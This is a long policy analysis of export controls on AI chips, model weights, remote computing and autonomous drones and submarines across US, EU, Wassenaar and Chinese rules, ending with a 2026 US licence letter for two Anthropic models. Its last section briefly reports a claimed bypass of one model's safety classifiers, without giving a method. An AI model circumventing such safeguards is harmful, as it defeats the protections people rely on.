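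Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Under the 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. AI developers train large models on thousands of chips working together, and officials expected slow links between chips to make such training impractical.

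| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 thresholds | Licence for China under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market. It is as fast as the H100 on the operations that matter most for AI, but its slower links kept it below the 2022 threshold. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the rule for relying too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. It adds that the drafters underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

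In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure stops designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each fall below 4,800. A chip now also needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next Chinese product, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the TPP threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second.

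A further update in December 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives the bandwidth limit as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the update also blacklisted 140 more companies and offered exemptions to countries that adopted similar controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

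The policy then changed direction twice. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, but it began to allow sales again that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200. That chip has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the original threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that these sales would help China develop better models and that the licence conditions would be hard to enforce.

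### The AI Diffusion Rule and its training threshold

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off from the chips.

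All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Israel, were in the middle tier. From 2025 to 2027, each could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies that met strict security conditions could get more.

The rule also created entry 4E091, the first control-list entry for model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in top-tier countries could receive these weights under an exception, but most license applications faced a presumption of denial.

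Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, although V3 competed with much more expensive models.

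The threshold has advantages. A company knows in advance whether it will need a licence, and officials can check the company's figure against how many chips it used and for how long. Unlike the 2013 entry, the threshold doesn't require anyone to define dangerous behaviour. It also leaves out nearly all academic research, because few universities could afford training on that scale.

The number of training operations is a poor measure of what a model can do. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which transfers much of the larger model's skill with far fewer operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers had also begun to improve their systems by letting them reason for longer when answering a question. This computing comes after training, so a count of training operations misses it, and two models with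 the same count can differ greatly in ability.

The entry also excluded published weights, which are usually exempt, and closed models less powerful than the best open model. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of controlled models. By July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a Chinese company could have removed some American models from US export control by publishing a model of its own.

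The threshold was almost irrelevant to autonomous weapons, because a model that recognises tanks has to run on a drone's small computer and needs a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations to train. Officials would still have to judge such a model by its purpose, as they would the Spanish company's drone package. But the entry would have covered a very large closed model that an Indian safety researcher wanted to examine, whatever the reason for the request.

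The rule also covered rented computing. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed some cloud services for Chinese AI developers would end in an illegal export of weights covered by 4E091. A provider that let a Chinese customer train a model above the threshold could not defend itself by arguing that it had only sold computing time.

None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS issued guidance in its place, including a policy statement on using advanced chips to train AI models. But BIS did not change the text of the regulations, and for 18 months exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

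Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, on 19 November 2026. The new rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The American control list now has no general entry for model weights, and the government used a letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

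### Licences for renting computing power

For years American export law did not treat renting a computer as exporting it. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shenzhen could therefore rent thousands of H100 chips in Malaysia even if it could not buy them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which the Chinese company iFlytek used A100 chips through cloud providers and other intermediaries.

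The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by controlling the chips in the data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The rule applies worldwide, and it covers chips already abroad if their use changes. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would regulate remote access directly.

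About 760 H100s reach the new threshold of twelve million. Their combined speed on 16-bit numbers is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, which is typical for large training runs, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about four months to perform as many as were used to train DeepSeek-V3. The new threshold therefore affects much smaller projects than entry 4E091 would have. Because it is based on capacity, it also covers computing for long chains of reasoning, not only for training.

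Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s in one building to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. The chips' combined TPP is 15.8 million, and the subsidiary's parent is Chinese, so the chips need a licence. They would still need one if they were split between two buildings and a network let the buildings share work, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". If the buildings have no such link, each stays below the threshold. The customer could still answer users' questions at both sites, but would find it much harder to train one large model across them.

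Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The American rules exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). China's 2020 catalogue restricts the same kind of technology.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, but this exemption does not cover a Brazilian university buying the same chips for its own research. The government has thus returned to sorting countries by risk, although it now names five countries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to most of the world.

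The rule's stated aim is to hinder research and development as well as military use. According to the text quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), it will undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI [Super Intelligence] models". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual origin.

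### How many restricted chips reached China

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports a much higher later figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose data show that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 to a million chips.

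The two figures differ partly because the first covers a single year, while the second appears to be a running total and includes later chips that use more power. Both depend on indirect evidence. If the higher figure is right, China illegally obtained 15 to 20 times as many chips as the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have let a middle-tier country import over three years.

Even China's legal computing capacity is hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its database covered only 10 to 20 percent of Chinese AI computing, based on an outside estimate of the total. Chinese owners began publishing less about their machines in the late 2010s, when such announcements often led to American sanctions, so the controls have made their own effects harder to measure.

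The November rule has already affected the rental market. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled within about two weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Delayed contracts may still go ahead under a licence, so the figure is an upper limit on the computing power Chinese companies have lost. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and to use overseas data centres mainly for running finished models.

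### What Chinese laboratories did with fewer chips

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity led Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives the example of Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent ran on H20 chips, which it could then buy without a licence. The paper concludes that more efficient methods had eroded the lead that the United States hoped to protect. DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800 chips, is a more famous example.

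DeepSeek's success is partly evidence of a badly chosen threshold, since the H800 calculated as fast as the H100 and was legal to sell until October 2023. Hunyuan-Large is better evidence that efficient methods can compensate for slower chips, since the H20 was much slower. But efficient methods do not favour the side with fewer chips for long, because Chinese laboratories publish many of theirs and American companies can use them on more and better chips.

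In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tracked how often programmers copied public code repositories for language models in order to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around controls on advanced computing. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them to small devices.

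The last of these matters for autonomous systems because a drone or an unmanned submarine can't carry a data centre and may lose its radio link, so its software has to run on a small onboard computer. Controls meant to slow the largest models may have encouraged research that makes smaller machines more capable. Jin and colleagues describe an association but do not show that the controls caused the shift. Companies everywhere wanted cheaper models in those years, and Chinese policy had favoured open-source software since at least 2015.

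Studies of the controls' effect on innovation also disagree because they measure different things. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research on 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. Companies that have to replace something they can no longer buy would be expected to do both. These increases do not show that the replacement was as good, or that AI laboratories got enough of it.

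Chinese models have not caught up on hard practical tasks. On some standard benchmarks, the gap between open models, many of them Chinese, and closed ones had shrunk from 8 percent to 1.7 percent, according to Stanford University figures cited by Jin and colleagues. But in the British and American government tests, Kimi K3 took full control of the simulated company network only once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski still think the gap is narrowing, because Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the exploit-writing test, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open model.

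The two comparisons differ because leading models all score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, which hides differences that appear in long tasks. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of the controls, because American companies also have more money and started earlier, and some Chinese laboratories trained on smuggled or rented chips. At most, the evidence shows that the controls raised costs and probably delayed Chinese developers, but did not prevent them from building strong models.

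### Joint research between the United States and China

Chip controls could discourage international research, for example by leaving one partner unable to run the other's experiments, even though they do not forbid co-writing papers with foreign colleagues. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links this to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites Stanford figures showing that the number of joint AI papers by the two countries grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, but by only 2.1 percent in 2021.

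The United States and China seem to have begun moving apart in AI research much earlier. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) examined almost two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. For each pair of countries, they calculated how many joint papers to expect if each country collaborated abroad as much as it actually did but chose its partners at random. The United States and China wrote more papers together each decade, but from 2000 onwards the total fell further and further below the expected number.

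These data end in 2021, so the chip controls can't explain the pattern. Gallo and colleagues mention the China Initiative, under which the US government investigated researchers with Chinese ties from 2018 to 2022. The pandemic also disrupted travel and visas. Any effect of the controls after 2022 would add to the effects of these causes, and no study has yet separated them.

Research on AI safety has been more resilient. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has kept that position since. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and counts of published papers omit findings that laboratories consider too dangerous to publish.

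## 2022 to 2026: deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the growth of separate lists

The United States made its chip rules alone or with a few allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement would have been the obvious place to turn them into common rules, since its lists already cover computers, electronics and unmanned vehicles. But every member must agree to add an entry, and most members have had sanctions on Russia, which is also a member, since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

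### Russia's veto

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter on events in 2025, reports that a Russian veto kept the arrangement's members from agreeing on several additions to its lists. Because the negotiations are confidential, outsiders can't see every proposal that failed. The best evidence of these proposals is the controls that a growing number of states and the European Union later adopted on items members had proposed and discussed in the arrangement, many of them in quantum computing and semiconductors.

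WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarises a CSIS analysis of Russia's motives. According to that analysis, Russia values its seat as a sign of international status and uses it to block proposals that could harm its economy or security. Many governments outside the arrangement copy its lists, and Russia buys Western technology through some of those countries. A new entry on the lists could eventually close some of these routes, so it would matter to Russia even though most members already refuse to supply it.

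The other members have no practical way to expel Russia. The founding text contains no procedure for it, and a decision by consensus would need Russia's own vote. In January 2024, American and European officials considered either excluding Russia or carrying on without it. The second idea became known as "Wassenaar minus one".

Despite the name, the remaining 41 members probably would not act together. They include India, Turkey and South Africa, none of which has joined the Western sanctions on Russia. States could follow the example of CoCom's members, who dissolved that body in 1994 and later founded another, but a new group might begin with far fewer than 41 states.

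### What the members still agree on

The arrangement has kept meeting. Because of the pandemic, its first plenary after the invasion was also its first since 2019. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), work on the lists had "progressed". The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reported that members had updated and improved them. These statements do not show how much the lists changed.

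At the December 2025 plenary, members could still agree to remove and clarify entries. Besides deleting the underwater vision entries mentioned earlier, they removed certain temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. They clarified entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also revised their guidelines on how companies should check their own exports, and reviewed membership applications without admitting anyone. The chair's statement mentions no new entry for AI, chips or autonomous vehicles.

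This work helps companies such as a laser maker that supplies car factories, which benefits when 42 countries draw the same line between industrial and military lasers. But the consensus rule favours deletions and clarifications over new entries. No member loses much when an obsolete sensor leaves the list, while a member that badly wants to buy a technology can block an entry for it.

The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth year, with South Korea as chair. No public statement of its outcome had appeared by 5 December.

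### Adopting the blocked entries country by country

Governments that wanted the blocked entries began to write them into national law, often in nearly the same words, which gives them common lists without a joint decision. But a state that acts first puts its exporters at a disadvantage until others follow.

American rules reduce that difficulty by giving other countries an incentive to adopt matching controls. In September 2024 the Commerce Department placed quantum computers, certain chip-making equipment and some 3D-printing equipment under new controls that apply to almost every destination. It created an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item, called Implemented Export Controls. An American company can ship a listed quantum computer part to a country on the approved list without applying for a licence, but needs one if the country has no matching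 control.

Officials decide item by item, so a government may qualify for quantum computers but not for chip-making equipment. The United States used similar reasoning when it granted the exemptions described earlier to Japan and the Netherlands in December 2024.

An older American exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, favours a fixed group of partners and allies, which a country can't join just by copying a new entry. The January 2026 easing of drone exports used this exception, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires exporters to notify and report their shipments. The newer exception is the better model for harmonisation because it rewards governments for what they control.

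The European Union needed another route, because its common list had always followed the multilateral regimes. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) still opens by stating that it implements internationally agreed controls. The first digit after the letter in an item's code usually shows the source of the control. For example, the drone entry 9A012 comes from Wassenaar and 9A112 from the Missile Technology Control Regime.

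The Commission adopted a new version of the EU dual-use control list on 8 September 2025, and it entered into force on 15 November. It included a "500 series" of emerging technologies, which Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes as the first items on the list that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on. Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual use list* says the update brought EU controls closer to those of the United States, which had already adopted many of them.

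The next update followed a year later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that it adds some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in advanced chip-making. The Commission described part of the update as "additional commitments accepted by EU Member States within the Wassenaar Arrangement". The chip items probably belong to that part, since the arrangement's statement for 2025 mentions the ceramic composites that the update also covers but not the chip items. If so, the Commission now treats a promise among willing members as a Wassenaar commitment even when the arrangement as a whole has made no decision.

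The Council and the European Parliament had two months to examine the update, so it could not take effect before November 2026.

### Speed against legitimacy

The main argument for acting outside the arrangement is speed, but the gain varies. A single government can add an entry within months, whereas the European list is updated yearly. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European list that took effect in November 2025 was based on a Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 and a missile list of 14 March 2024. Those controls therefore took 11 and 20 months to reach European law. The new 500 series came more than a year after the American rule of September 2024, a delay that can cover most of an AI chip's product generation.

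The separate lists put at risk the arrangement's standing with countries outside it. György Molnár, who heads its secretariat, calls the arrangement's lists "a global standard" and "a public good" in Molnár (2026), *General Debate Statement*, a speech to the parties of the Arms Trade Treaty. The secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Because Russia, India and the United States have all accepted the arrangement's lists, a government in Asia or Latin America can adopt them without appearing to take sides. A list from Washington and its allies would be harder to present as neutral, especially one whose main entries follow American restrictions on China.

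China, Malaysia and Singapore have never belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and much of the disputed trade in AI chips takes place in Malaysia and Singapore. Separate lists also create gaps among members, because a member that declines to add a blocked entry to its own list can still sell the item lawfully.

The group of willing states also depends heavily on the United States. SIPRI notes that Western governments coordinated their arms embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025 because American policy had changed. A waiver that one government grants is equally vulnerable to policy changes, since the next administration can withdraw it.

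Separate lists look justified for technologies that only a few countries can supply. The clearest case is advanced chip-making equipment, where the consent of most Wassenaar members adds little. Separate lists suit drones poorly, because so many countries make them and the largest producer is outside the arrangement. The 500 series and its national counterparts have concentrated on other technologies. The United States did change its drone rules without waiting for the arrangement, but it did so to loosen them.

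### The American three-hour line

A final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), in effect since 13 August 2026, raised the endurance threshold for national security controls on civil drones from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the test of stability in gusts. Drones below the new threshold stay on the control list, but only under anti-terrorism controls. These apply to few countries, so exporters can send the drones to most destinations without a licence.

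The rule has several exceptions. Drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres remain under missile controls, as Steptoe explains, and sales to military users in certain countries still need a licence. A short-endurance drone also stays under the stricter controls if it carries certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation equipment, because a buyer could otherwise buy a cheap drone and remove the equipment.

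A separate test applies to military designs. If a company adds even one feature for a military customer that a civil version would lack, it must consider whether the drone falls under a stricter entry for military aircraft. A drone adapted to find armoured vehicles could meet that test even if it can fly only for a short time.

The timing makes the commercial aims plain. President Trump announced tariffs on imported drones the same day, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). The rate is 100 percent for drones above 25 kilograms and several other categories, and 25 percent for most smaller ones. It is at most 15 percent for products from the European Union, Japan, South Korea and some other partners, but only if substantially all their critical components and technology come from those places or the United States. A European drone with Chinese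 motors could therefore lose the lower rate.

### China's drone controls

China's decisions matter more to the drone trade than any other government's. The Chinese company DJI has more than two-thirds of the world market, according to AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026).

Guo Xiaobing, who directs a research centre on arms control and export control in Beijing, traces China's recent drone export rules in Yicai's *优化无人机出口管制及时且必要* (2026). In July 2023 the government placed export controls on powerful drone engines, certain radars and communications equipment, and anti-drone systems. It also placed temporary controls on drones above seven kilograms with a high potential for military use. A year later it ended the temporary controls and added controls on precise inertial equipment, which tracks a drone's motion without satellite signals.

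On 5 August 2026 the Chinese government ordered strict case-by-case review of all listed drones, key components and related technology bound for the United States. These exports can't use any simplified licensing procedure, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). AFP describes the measure as a response to American trade sanctions over forced labour and national security.

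On 19 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) revised the list itself in *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号*, which took effect on 18 November. The revision set the main threshold for complete drones at an endurance of three hours. Drones with an endurance between 30 minutes and three hours remain on the list if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of at least 46.3 km/h. Exporters of these drones can register the details of each shipment and obtain a certificate without waiting for an ordinary licence. The threshold for spraying drones rose from 20 litres to 80.

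AFP reported the revision as a tightening, while Guo describes a mixture. Both descriptions have some basis, because the government loosened its rules for many complete drones and extended them for parts and knowledge. The new entries include:

- every autopilot specially designed for a drone;
- brushless motors of at least 48 volts and 3 kilowatts that also meet limits on weight and speed;
- the electronic controllers for those motors, and large carbon-fibre propeller blades;
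- technology for flight control, autonomous navigation and avoiding obstacles.

The list also covers drone engines with a continuous power above 16 kilowatts and turbojets with a thrust of at least 400 newtons. Another engine entry uses Wassenaar's altitude limit of 50,000 feet. The Chinese text gives this as 15,420 metres, but the correct conversion is 15,240.

Guo attributes the higher thresholds mainly to technical progress. Yet he estimates that the endurance of mainstream commercial drones has recently risen by only 10 to 20 percent, which hardly explains a threshold three times as high. His other explanation, competition, is more convincing. He cites growing foreign rivals and the American decisions of January and August to ease exports. The Chinese government adopted the same three-hour threshold about two months after the American rule took effect.

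The controls on parts give the Chinese government influence over drones that other countries build. The listed motors can lift heavy drones used for cargo or spraying, and foreign manufacturers that depend on them must now wait for a Chinese licence. American manufacturers also face strict review under the August order, and American tariffs apply to many of the same parts.

China's customs officers can also catch products designed to fall just short of a threshold. If an unlisted item's characteristics are close to the threshold, the exporter must declare them, and customs can hold the goods while it resolves any doubts. A drone advertised with an endurance of two hours and 55 minutes would probably be checked in this way.

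### Four items under four lists

The table compares the treatment of four civil products, assuming they were designed for ordinary customers and carry no sensitive sensors. The drone flies for four hours, beyond its operator's sight, with a range below 300 kilometres.

| Item | Wassenaar | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-endurance drone | Listed from 1 hour, or from 30 minutes if stable in gusts of 46.3 km/h | Same thresholds | National security controls from 3 hours | Ordinary licensing from 3 hours; registration from 30 minutes if stable in gusts of 46.3 km/h |
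| Its autopilot | No general entry for the hardware; covers software specially designed or modified to operate a listed drone | Same, plus missile-related entries for long-range aircraft | Similar, but software controls are lighter if the drone flies for less than 3 hours | Every autopilot specially designed for a drone |
| Swarming software | Covered if specially designed or modified to operate a listed drone | Same | Munitions List, for flight control systems that let drones avoid each other and stay together | Covered if specially designed for a listed drone; swarm-control technology also named |
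| Unmanned submarine | Listed if designed to decide its course without real-time human help | Same | Same test for smaller vessels; Munitions List above 3,000 lb if designed to run for over 24 hours or 70 nautical miles without human interaction | No entry in the October 2026 drone announcement |

The four lists are less harmonised than their shared coverage of the drone suggests. If the drone could fly for two hours instead of four, an exporter in Germany would need a licence to send it to Brazil, while an American exporter would normally not need one. A Chinese exporter would register the shipment if the drone could handle the gusts, and could otherwise send it freely.

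European companies therefore carry the heaviest burden for this class of drone. The European Union could relieve them by widening general licences, but it can't raise the common threshold without departing from Wassenaar's list. A state can add an entry alone more easily than it can remove one, because controlling more than the common list breaks no promise to the other members. Raising the threshold for everyone would again require consensus, and a country such as Ukraine, which faces frequent drone attacks, might object even if Russia did not.

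The lists differ most in scope on autopilots. A circuit board that keeps a small hobby drone level is "specially designed" for a drone, so China's entry seems to cover it, with no threshold for accuracy or range. The missile-related entries in the European and American lists also mention autopilots, but they apply to aircraft with missile-like ranges.

The American munitions entry on swarming describes what the drones do together, while the Wassenaar entry depends on which drone the developer wrote the software for. Software that coordinates 200 small drones for a light show would fall outside the Wassenaar entry if each drone could fly for only 20 minutes. China also controls radio equipment specially designed to let one station direct more than ten listed drones.

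China's cell for submarines is blank because the announcement deals with aircraft, but other parts of Chinese law may still require a licence to export one.

### Entries that refer to autonomy itself

The few entries that refer to autonomy directly define it in very different ways.

The Wassenaar and European test for unmanned submarines is yes-or-no, so it needs no measurement, and it covers much civil research equipment. A small vehicle that reroutes itself around a reef can meet the test just as a large one that crosses an ocean can.

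American officials wanted to single out large vessels. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) explains the figures used in the Munitions List since 15 September 2025. A vessel of more than 3,000 pounds is big enough to carry significant weapons, such as torpedoes or mines. Twenty-four hours is about how long the information behind a military or intelligence mission stays useful. A vessel that operates alone for that long must notice and adapt to changes in its surroundings, its mission and its own condition. The alternative limit of 70 nautical miles is roughly the distance it covers in 24 hours at three knots.

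This entry measures autonomy in hours without human interaction, whereas the drone entries have no such measure. An engineer can test the duration and a buyer can find it in a specification. But duration is an imperfect measure of judgement. A vessel could follow a simple fixed route for two days, while a more capable one might make difficult choices during a six-hour mission. The weight limit excludes most simple vehicles from the entry, but it also leaves small, highly capable ones to the dual-use rules.

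Companies told the State Department that the entry would cover vessels in ordinary civil use, including some HUGIN models from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Officials kept the entry and added an exemption for vessels of up to 8,000 pounds used for research, repairs to civil infrastructure, or search and rescue. K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption* (2025) gives the example of a contractor that uses its own vessel to survey the seabed for a foreign customer. The contractor can use the exemption for the survey, but not to sell the vessel to the customer.

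A survey vessel could therefore leave Norway as a dual-use item and, with no change to its engineering, be classed as a munition when its American owner sends it abroad again. The two governments differ only in how much weight they give to its possible military use.

The Munitions List treats autonomy inconsistently from one category to another. For military ground vehicles, the type of control is "irrelevant" (Federal Register, 2025), so a robot and a crewed vehicle face the same criteria. In the aircraft category, by contrast, the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* refers to "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems".

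China's October announcement contains the most unusual attempt. One entry covers technology with which people and machines jointly control unmanned platforms on difficult terrain where communications are weak. The technology must meet all five of these conditions:

- it compresses images by at least 75 percent while keeping their meaning;
- it reconstructs each image within 150 milliseconds;
- the platform's own computer correctly interprets at least 70 percent of task sequences;
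- it responds to ordinary language within one second;
- it completes at least 95 percent of tasks in unfamiliar environments.

This entry comes close to a control on AI research. It covers robots that understand spoken or written orders and carry them out when their link to the operator is poor, as well as the knowledge needed to build them. A team working on language models for rescue robots could fall under the entry even if it had designed nothing for military use.

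The announcement sets reference conditions for endurance but no standard test for the percentages. A robot may complete 95 percent of its tasks on a gravel track and 60 percent in a collapsed building. A developer could choose the harder course to avoid a licence or the easier one to impress customers. Other governments would need to agree on comparable conditions, including the terrain, the tasks and the amount of human help, before they could adopt a performance test for autonomy.

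### Shared thresholds between rivals

Some of the differences in the table are technical ones that experts could settle, such as whether the cutoff for civil drones should be one hour or three, or whether an autopilot needs an accuracy threshold. Agreement would have commercial consequences, as the American and Chinese changes show, but each side could state its preferred cutoff in a unit the other accepts. Agreeing on a unit for autonomy would take longer, and most of that work is also technical.

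The choice of which countries to restrict is political. In January 2026 China banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, and to anyone else whose use of them would help increase Japan's military strength. Adjusting a technical threshold would not change such an order. Jiang, Xiong and Shi (2026), in *中国出口管制的常态化演进*, discuss it alongside an earlier order on exports to the United States and see Chinese controls becoming more targeted at particular countries.

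China's commerce ministry is willing to discuss its rules. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that the ministry notified governments with which it holds export control talks before announcing the October revision. Such talks could clarify definitions and reduce accidental violations, even between governments that refuse each other's applications.

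The shared three-hour threshold does little to align Chinese and American controls. A Chinese company can register a gust-resistant two-hour drone and send it to Brazil, but the August order requires strict review if the buyer is American. A civilian buyer in China can probably receive a comparable American drone without a licence, but a Chinese military buyer can't. At four hours, both governments require a licence, and each can use that requirement to keep the drone from the other's armed forces.

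## June 2026: the United States requires export licences for two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required export licences for two AI models by writing to the company that made them. This took an afternoon, whereas changing a control list takes months even when one government acts alone. The United States had never before used export controls to limit who could use an AI model. It lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court has decided whether they were lawful.

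### Two letters and a reversal

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of approved partners for defensive cybersecurity.

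At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such a letter allows the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without issuing a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

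Lutnick's letter was much broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it could export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg obtained. The letter also covered deemed exports, so the company needed a licence to give the models to its own foreign employees in the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all users worldwide, including Americans.

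According to the government's account, another company found a serious way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes this account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor capabilities that other public models already had.

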